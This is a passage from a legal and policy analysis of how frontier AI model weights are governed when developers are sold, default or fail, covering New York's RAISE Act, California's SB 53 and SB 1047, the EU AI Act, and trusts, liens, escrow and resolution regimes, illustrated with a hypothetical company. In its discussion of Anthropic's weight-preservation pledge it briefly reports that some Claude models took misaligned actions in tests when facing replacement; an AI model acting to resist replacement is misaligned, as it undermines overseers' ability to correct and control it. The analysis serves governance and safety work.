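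The rule had an obvious loophole. If Harrow sold the weights but kept a minor right, such as permission to use the model for research, Marlow would not become the responsible developer. It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered a lender that took the weights after a default. It would still have covered the simplest case, a complete sale.

The buyer rule was still in the Act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, judging by the text in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, which gives an effective date of 19 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March, so the rule may technically have been in effect for eight days. The final Act omits the rule and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

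Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the original Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments aligned the Act with California's law, which has no buyer rule. New York therefore probably dropped the rule because it copied California's definitions, not because anyone had shown that the rule was a bad idea.

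The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same training test and $500 million threshold as SB 53, but adds a disclosure requirement that California lacks. A large frontier developer must file a statement with the state and renew it every two years, or sooner in some cases, including "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The state will therefore learn of some sales, but possibly only after they have happened.

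The statement must name the developer and its major owners, but the law doesn't expressly require it to name the affiliate that owns the weights. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, while a publicly traded one must list only those with at least 50%, so it may have no owners to name. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

It is unclear whether a buyer has to file a statement. The requirement applies to large frontier developers, but the penalty clause refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a required statement. New York could argue that this includes a buyer, and the buyer would reply that the Act never required it to file.

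Other parts of the final Act also affect weights:

- A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving a partner a full copy of a new model can therefore require a public transparency report, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.
- Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 2025 bill would have made developers report a theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.
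- The legal definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The attorney general might use this to argue that Harrow Labs and Harrow Models trained the model together and share the duties.

Under the final Act, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The 2025 bill would have allowed a fine of up to 5% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation, or $50 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion. Even a thinly funded subsidiary could probably pay the final Act's fines, so a developer would have little reason to hide assets from the state.

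Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure on frontier AI. Whether such a measure covers a new owner depends largely on whether it defines a developer as whoever trained the model or whoever owns it.

### SB 1047 and structures built to avoid liability

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required a court to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable if it found that they had taken steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the resulting structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or court orders under the law. New York's 2025 bill used essentially the same wording, but neither New York's final Act nor SB 53 has such a clause.

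The best argument for the clause is that ordinary veil-piercing comes too late and is too hard to predict. Victims may spend years proving that a parent abused its subsidiary, and a group with good lawyers and tidy records may win even if it designed the structure to leave victims unpaid. Under SB 1047, a court would have given more weight to why the group chose the structure than to how well it kept its records. If Harrow Group knew that a court could make it pay for Harrow Labs' violations, it would have more reason to pay for safeguards.

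Opponents can reply that limiting liability is one of the normal purposes of a company, and that "unreasonably" gives a board little guidance. A developer might put its weights in a separate company to protect them from thieves or creditors, and a court could later treat that decision as an attempt to avoid liability to victims. Neither bill defined "affiliated entities", so a large investor might also have feared becoming liable for a developer it did not control. Delaware law normally decides when shareholders must pay a Delaware company's debts, so a California court applying the clause to such a company would have faced a dispute about which state's law governed.

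These objections are better reasons to draft the clause more clearly than to drop the idea. The clause required both a bad purpose and a bad result, so a group that kept enough money or insurance in the operating company would have faced little risk from it. It also applied only to claims under the bill. Newsom did not criticise the clause in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models without considering whether developers used them in high-risk settings.

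### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. If Harrow Models pays Harrow Labs to train a model and then markets it in Europe as its own, Harrow Models is the provider. This definition covers corporate groups better than the American one, because a company cannot avoid the duties by paying an affiliate to do the training.

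The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose systemic risk. Their providers must assess and reduce those risks and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with $40 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion. It is less clear whether the rest of the group's turnover counts toward the 3%.

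A company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies one, can take on the provider's duties (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). This rule covers complete systems, such as software for screening job applicants, not the models inside them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties are then generally limited to the modification.

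The EU's code of practice, also from 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs its safety and security chapter promises to protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. Models less capable than one already published are exempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Buying the weights does not make a company a signatory. If the buyer is a provider, it must still comply, but it can choose another way to do so.

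### A creditor that takes the weights

Suppose Harrow Models defaults, and a bank takes the weights and hires Dunmore, the data-centre company, to sell access to the model. The bank has never trained a model, so it is not a frontier developer under SB 53 or the final RAISE Act. It therefore does not have to publish a framework, explain how it protects the weights or report a catastrophe.

The bank might then retrain the model slightly to remove its refusals. Under both laws, the computing from the original training still counts, so the modified model is a frontier model. But the bank is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ calculations. A regulator could argue that the bank inherits the original computing along with the weights, but the wording does not support this well. The bank could therefore make the model much more dangerous without becoming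 a regulated developer.

In Europe, the bank would find it harder to avoid regulation. It does not clearly fit the definition of a provider, because it did not develop the model or have it developed. But EU product law generally treats a company that sells a product under its own name as the manufacturer, and the Commission would probably take a similar view of a bank that marketed the model as its own.

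The American gap matters less if the buyer already trains frontier models. If Google bought Harrow's weights, it would already be a large frontier developer, so its framework would probably have to cover the new model. The gap is more likely to matter if the buyer is an investment fund, lender or cloud company that does no large-scale training. Such a buyer would still face export controls and ordinary negligence claims, but neither would require it to publish a safety plan in advance.

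*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests regulating AI companies instead of individual models, partly because developers now change their models almost every week. This would cover a developer's internal models and research practices as well as its products. But it would not cover the bank unless the law also regulated any company that holds a frontier model's weights.

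### A company with a licence

A licensee is not a frontier developer either, unless it has trained a frontier model of its own. Castell, which uses Harrow's model through an API, has no duties under SB 53 or RAISE. This is sensible because Harrow can still monitor the model and cut Castell off.

This makes less sense if the licensee has a full copy of the weights. Suppose Dunmore runs them for its own customers until 2032. Harrow Labs must publish a report when it first gives Dunmore a new model, but Dunmore takes on none of the duties. If Harrow Labs later goes bankrupt, the model could remain in use with no regulated company able to oversee it. The buyer rule that New York abandoned would not have helped, because Harrow would have kept ownership of the model.

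A licensee that changes the model may face different rules. Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, extended developers' duties to companies that intentionally and substantially modify an AI system, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. In California and New York, developers' duties instead apply only when a very large amount of computing is used. Under the EU guidelines, Dunmore would become the provider of its modified model if its changes passed the one-third threshold.

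Microsoft, which has a licence to OpenAI's models, is a harder case. If it trains a model above the threshold, it is itself a large frontier developer and needs a framework for its "frontier models". Neither American law specifies whether those include a model that OpenAI trained and owns but Microsoft runs on its own machines.

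## Which legal devices could tie safety promises to the weights themselves?

A developer could tie its safety promises to its weights by putting the weights in a protected company or a trust, giving an outsider a veto, or leaving instructions with an escrow agent. A legislature could also write special rules for developers that fail. Other industries use all five, but no leading developer has announced that it uses any of them for its weights. Developers still rely mostly on promises they made on their own and can withdraw without anyone's consent.

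### Promises a company makes alone

Anthropic's scaling policy, its published plan for managing catastrophic risks, once committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

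The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contains promises to delay, but their conditions depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. If the race is close and one competitor can't make such an argument, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

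Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protections it already had, though it turned some future ones, including RAND's security level SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. According to the blogger Zvi's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

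Anthropic could make the change because it had kept the power to do so. Under the current policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Other changes loosened the policy, including one in May 2025 that excluded more kinds of insider from the company's security standard.

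Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the policy directly. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, but Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* states that a separate document serves as the company's framework under that law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive statements, and investors can sue over false ones. But it is hard to accuse a company of deception for revising a policy that it always said might change.

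When Anthropic went public in November, Dario Amodei made a new promise to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times. The promise has no exception for competitors, but it is only a sentence in a message, and thezvi had concluded from the preliminary prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so because users and researchers value some old models, because some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement, and because it thinks models might conceivably have interests of their own. It now also interviews models about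 their retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen no other lab go as far.

No one could enforce this promise either. Customers have no contract that includes it, a model cannot sue, and a future board could withdraw it. The promise would also end if the company did. A bankruptcy trustee liquidating Anthropic could sell the old weights or ask to delete them, and Anthropic would cease to exist if a competitor absorbed it in a merger. Anthropic will probably keep its word while it is healthy, because storing a few disks costs it very little, but the promise would be most useful after the company failed.

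### A bankruptcy-remote company

The first of the five devices is a company designed to stay out of bankruptcy, even if the rest of its group fails. In the Harrow group, Harrow Models already owns the weights and licenses them to Harrow Labs. To make Harrow Models bankruptcy-remote, its lawyers would add five things:

1. A charter that lets it do nothing except own, guard and license the weights.
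2. A ban on borrowing and on guaranteeing anyone else's debts, which leaves it with few creditors.
3. Its own accounts, contracts and staff, and a fair licence fee from Harrow Labs.
4. A promise from everyone it deals with not to force it into bankruptcy.
5. An independent director, who must agree before it files for bankruptcy, sells the weights or changes these rules.

Restaurant chains use this structure to borrow money. In 2007 Domino's Pizza moved its trademarks and franchise contracts into bankruptcy-remote subsidiaries, which borrowed against them and licensed the brand back to the parent. If the parent fails, the lenders should still be able to rely on the brand for repayment. Such deals often name a backup manager who can take over the business.

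Harrow could use the same structure for safety by putting conditions in the licence. The licence would allow Harrow Labs to run the model only with approved classifiers and security, and Harrow Labs would lose the licence if it switched them off. Unlike Domino's subsidiaries, Harrow Models should not borrow. It is just as important that Harrow Models not guarantee other companies' debts, because a single guarantee was enough to expose ModelCo's weights to another company's lenders.

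The main danger is that a judge might ignore the separation. Under substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court can pool the assets and debts of several companies as if they were one. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware set a strict test for this in *In re Owens Corning* (2005). Either creditors must have dealt with the companies as one because the companies had disregarded their separateness, or the companies' affairs must be so entangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. A developer could meet that test by accident. The parent's creditors would have a reasonable case for pooling if the same engineers worked for every Harrow company, Harrow Labs paid no licence fee and nobody could tell which company had paid for which training run.

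The independent director can also fail. When the shopping-mall owner General Growth Properties filed for bankruptcy in 2009, it also put many of its bankruptcy-remote subsidiaries into bankruptcy, including some that could pay their debts. It had replaced some of the subsidiaries' independent managers shortly beforehand. The judge let the cases continue and held that the managers could consider the interests of the whole group. Harrow's charter should therefore make it hard to replace the independent director, for example by requiring the consent of the safety institute Ostrey. The director can still only veto the decisions listed in the charter, so Harrow Group's leaders could drop a costly safeguard that the charter doesn't mention.

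Besides the weights, Harrow Models should own current copies of the classifiers, red-team records and signing keys, and have a contract with a backup operator who knows how to use them. If only Harrow Labs holds the safety assets and it goes bankrupt, Harrow Models will have a model that nobody can run safely.

### A purpose trust or foundation

Harrow Group can still sell its shares in a bankruptcy-remote subsidiary. To prevent this, it could transfer the voting shares, or the weights themselves, to an owner without shareholders, such as a purpose trust or a foundation. The trustees of a purpose trust must use its assets for a stated purpose. Because the trust has no beneficiaries who could complain, its founding document names an enforcer who can take the trustees to court. A foundation works similarly, but is a legal person with its own board.

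In 2022 the owners of the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust. A nonprofit that funds environmental work received the other 98%, which carry no votes. A foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk by holding most of the company's votes, and a public authority supervises the foundation.

If Harrow Group followed Patagonia's example, a trust would hold the voting shares in Harrow Models. Harrow Group would keep the non-voting shares and still receive the profits from the licence. A bank that took those shares after a default would get the profits but no control over the weights. A buyer such as Marlow would get the same shares and a licence that the trustees could end if the buyer broke the safety conditions.

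This differs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements. Neither Anthropic's Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation is known to own any weights, so the directors they choose can still sell the weights or pledge them as collateral.

The hardest problem for a trust is keeping control of future models. The trust controls Harrow Models, which owns this year's weights, but Harrow Labs trains next year's, so the trust may end up controlling only outdated weights. Harrow Labs could agree in advance to assign all future weights to Harrow Models. However, a bankrupt Harrow Labs might reject that agreement, and lenders who paid for the new training run would fight to keep the resulting weights.

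The other problem is that if the trust depends on Harrow Labs' licence fees, the trustees cannot cancel the licence without losing the income that pays for the guards. Suppose guarding the weights and maintaining the safety tools costs $50 million a year. A trust that spent 4% of its savings each year would need $1.25 billion to cover this without the fees. Harrow would have to give the trust that money while the group was rich, because creditors can ask a court to undo gifts that a struggling company makes.

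### A guardian with a veto and a lien

Harrow could keep ownership of the weights and give Ostrey a contractual veto over certain decisions, such as sending the weights to a new company or releasing a model without its classifiers. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this. They observe that outsiders at most labs can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They would start by having each lab publish who inside it can stop a system and who answers for its decisions, a step the lab can take alone. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop a system, and a law would eventually make that power last.

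An ordinary contract gives Ostrey little protection if Harrow goes bankrupt, so Harrow could add a lien. US law lets a lien secure a promise to do something as well as a debt. The contract would fix the damages for breaking it at, say, $500 million, and Harrow Models would pledge the weights as security. If Ostrey files notice of the lien before any bank files its own, Ostrey ranks ahead of the banks.

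Many American cities protect affordable housing this way. A city helps a family buy a home below the market price, the family promises to resell it only to another household of modest means, and the city takes a lien on the home. The city usually also records the resale restriction on the land register, which makes it binding on later owners. Courts rarely enforce such restrictions against new owners of other kinds of property, such as a secret file, so Ostrey's lien would have to provide most of the protection.

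In bankruptcy, a judge can approve a free-and-clear sale, which ends Ostrey's veto over the model but, because of the lien, pays Ostrey from the proceeds. That payment still affects who wins the auction. Suppose Marlow bids $3 billion and refuses to accept the veto, while a more careful company bids $2.6 billion and takes over Ostrey's contract. If Marlow wins, Ostrey gets $500 million and the other creditors share $2.5 billion. If the careful company wins, nobody has broken the contract, so Ostrey has no claim and the other creditors share the full $2.6 billion, $100 million more than they would get from Marlow's higher bid.

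That calculation depends on the judge accepting the $500 million. Courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that looks like a penalty. Ostrey would struggle to show it had lost $500 million itself, because most of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on the public. Ostrey would have a stronger claim if it had lent Harrow money or paid for some of its safety research.

Before bankruptcy, Ostrey's veto is useful only if Ostrey learns of a transfer in time to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping still makes a difference. They add that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". Harrow could enforce the veto technically by giving Ostrey one of the keys needed to decrypt the weights for export. Managers could not then copy the file to a partner before Ostrey agreed. Ostrey would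 have to answer quickly in an emergency, and thieves would have a reason to attack it, though its key alone would not decrypt the file.

A guardian can come to serve the company it is supposed to restrain. Ostrey's staff may hope for jobs at Harrow, or Ostrey may depend on Harrow's fees. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside supervisors who are neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, even when they work inside its building. Ostrey could also demand money for its consent. Paying Ostrey a fixed sum in advance would reduce both risks, as would appointing a second guardian who could replace Ostrey if it stopped doing its job.

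### Escrow

Escrow can protect customers as well as lenders. Companies that depend on a small supplier's software often have an escrow agent hold the source code, so they can maintain the program if the supplier fails. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, requires similar deposits from the companies that run domain endings such as .com. When the operator of .wed failed in 2017, ICANN moved the domain to an emergency operator.

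Harrow would have to choose what to deposit and what the agent should do with it:

- The full weights would let someone revive the model after a disaster. If the agent can read them, however, a thief can steal them from the agent.
- One share of a split encryption key is safer, since the agent cannot open anything alone. This works only if the other shareholders, and an encrypted copy of the weights, survive the failure.
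- Classifiers, evaluation sets and other safety tools would help a buyer run the model safely. Red-team records should stay encrypted.

Contracts for business customers already deal with escrow, but mainly to protect the customer's access to a model rather than to enforce safety promises. State of AI's *AI Exit Clauses and Model-Weight Escrow*, a consultant's guide, recommends quarterly deposits of models that a supplier has adapted for one customer, so that the customer can keep using them if the supplier fails. It notes that suppliers will rarely let the weights of their proprietary models leave their systems, and suggests that customers in those cases ask for exports of their training data, evaluation sets and guardrail settings. A customer who gets those can rebuild something similar, but has no reason to care whether a careless buyer acquires the supplier's main model.

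If Harrow Models left instructions to delete the weights or give them to Ostrey when it files for bankruptcy, those instructions would usually be unenforceable, like other clauses triggered by the filing. Harrow could instead use an earlier trigger, such as failing to pay its security staff for 30 days. It could also give Ostrey a genuine licence to the safety tools. Bankruptcy law protects licensees' rights under agreements that supplement a licence, which can include escrow agreements, so Ostrey would be more likely to get the tools as a licensee than as a mere recipient. The licence would not give it control of the weights.

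Escrow would suit Anthropic's preservation promise well. An archive or university could hold encrypted copies of retired models, with a prepaid storage budget and a rule about who may reopen them. The models could then outlast the company, but thieves would have another place to steal them from, perhaps for decades. That risk may be acceptable for an old model that others have long surpassed, but it is much harder to justify for the newest one.

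### A special regime for failed developers

Private arrangements have to work within the ordinary bankruptcy system. A legislature could replace that system for frontier developers, as Congress has for banks, which cannot use the Bankruptcy Code when they fail. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, and by Monday a temporary "bridge bank" run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was open. The largest US banking groups must also file resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how they could fail without causing a wider crisis.

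Britain has a special administration regime for companies that provide essential services. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, a court appointed administrators who had to put keeping customers supplied ahead of getting the most for creditors. The government funded the administration until another supplier, Octopus, took over the business about a year later.

A regime for AI developers could combine the two. Each developer would file an annual plan listing every copy of its most capable models, who holds the keys and which safety assets go with each model. If a developer failed, an administrator would take charge, and their first duty would be to secure the weights. Any buyer would have to show that it could guard the weights and run the safeguards, and the administrator could delete a dangerous model if no suitable buyer wanted it. In the United States, only Congress could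 do all this, because bankruptcy law is federal. A state could still restrict transfers of dangerous weights, and the 23andMe case suggests that a bankrupt seller would normally have to comply.

Someone would have to pay to guard the model, or to keep it running, if its developer failed. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or roughly $49 million a day, according to La Nación's *Anthropic cotizará en el Nasdaq bajo el nombre ANT*. An administrator could reduce spending by stopping training and turning away some customers, and guarding an idle model would cost far less. But customers may depend on the service by then, and keeping even part of it running for a year could cost billions. A levy on developers, collected while they are financially healthy, would be fairer than a bailout.

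The regime would also give the government access to the weights of a failed company, and officials might prefer to keep them. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 showed that the government can act within hours and without giving reasons. A good law would therefore let a court review the administrator's decisions and forbid the government from using the model without separate authority. Bank-style resolution normally begins only when a company is failing, so the law would also need powers over healthy companies to help when a developer changes its mind about its safety promises.

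### Five devices against five threats

The table assumes that Harrow Group uses one device at a time and drafts it well.

| Device | Theft | Secured lender | Bankruptcy court | Buyer | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy-remote company | Helps only if it has its own staff and keys | Strong if it cannot borrow or give guarantees | Good if the judge respects the separation | Weak, since a buyer of the parent gets control | Weak beyond the decisions that need the independent director |
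| Purpose trust or foundation | No help by itself | Strong for the weights it controls | Good if the group was solvent when it made the transfer | Strong, since a buyer of the parent gets no control | Strong for existing models, weak for new ones |
| Guardian with a lien | Some help if it holds a key | Good if the guardian filed first | The guardian may get money but lose its veto | Moderate, since the lien favours bidders who accept the veto | Good while the guardian is informed and independent |
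| Escrow | Harmful if the agent holds a readable copy | Little help | Uncertain, depending on the trigger | May supply safety tools but cannot make the buyer use them | Protects against deletion but not misuse |
| Special regime | Can require and fund guards | Strong if the law puts safety ahead of lenders | Replaces the ordinary process | Strong, since the buyer needs approval | No help unless the law also covers healthy companies |

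Harrow could cover most of the gaps by combining the private devices. The trust would hold the voting shares in Harrow Models. Harrow Models would own the weights and the safety assets together, and its charter would ban debt and guarantees. Ostrey would hold one key and a veto over transfers, and an escrow agent would hold another key and encrypted copies of the safety tools.

If Harrow Group then defaulted, its banks could take its non-voting shares and whatever else it owned. If Marlow bought the group, it would need the trustees' cooperation to change how anyone used the model. If the managers wanted to send the weights to a partner with poor security, they would need Ostrey's key. Two gaps would remain. Someone could steal the weights from a machine that was running the model, and the arrangement would not cover the next model if the group managed to train it somewhere else.

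### Who uses or proposes them?

Companies that buy chips for AI developers already use separate legal entities to protect lenders, but no leading developer is known to use one to protect its weights for safety reasons.

Anthropic and OpenAI have come closest to having an outside guardian. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. This access would help outsiders detect problems, but neither pledge gives the evaluators a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would supply a veto. Fan and Nguyen instead propose a law that would require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a committee could slow a careless transfer of the weights, but it would not bind a lender or buyer.

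### Cost, entrenchment and rigidity

Investors might charge more for financing if they could never seize the weights. Suppose Harrow borrows $10 billion, and its banks would lower the interest rate by half a percentage point in return for a lien on the weights. Refusing the lien would then cost Harrow $50 million a year. A leading developer could afford that, but a smaller one might not. The actual cost may be lower, because lenders already prefer chips to weights as collateral.

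Shareholders might also pay less for their shares, since they could not sell the model to the highest bidder. Anthropic's listing is weak evidence against this. Its shares rose more than 34% on their first day, according to Hindustan Times, even though the company had warned that its governance might discourage takeover bids. But Anthropic's structure does not keep the weights from creditors, and buyers were mostly betting on its growth.

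A second objection is that these devices entrench insiders. Michael Hiltzik complains in the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's public shareholders will have "zero voice" and must trust the founders to do right by humanity. A trust whose trustees were the founders' friends would make this worse.

But the same devices can restrain insiders. Ostrey's key would stop Harrow's founders, as well as Marlow, from moving the weights. Whether a device entrenches anyone depends on who appoints the guardian and how much the guardian controls. Harrow could limit the veto to a short list of decisions about the weights, so that shareholders could still replace managers who ran the business badly. It could also let an outside body fill vacancies among the trustees.

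Rigidity is a more serious objection, and Anthropic's experience supports it. The company says specific lists of controls for future models were too rigid. Its first scaling policy called for tests every three months, and in 2024 it admitted that one round had finished three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because rushing made the tests worse. If a lien had secured the original promise, the delay could have put Anthropic in default.

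The competitive argument for dropping the pause pledge is much weaker for promises about custody of the weights. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind, but one that promises never to sell its weights without their classifiers gives up almost nothing while it stays in business. Harrow should therefore attach these devices to a few promises that will not go out of date, about who may hold the weights, which safety assets must be transferred with them, and who must agree before anyone deletes them.
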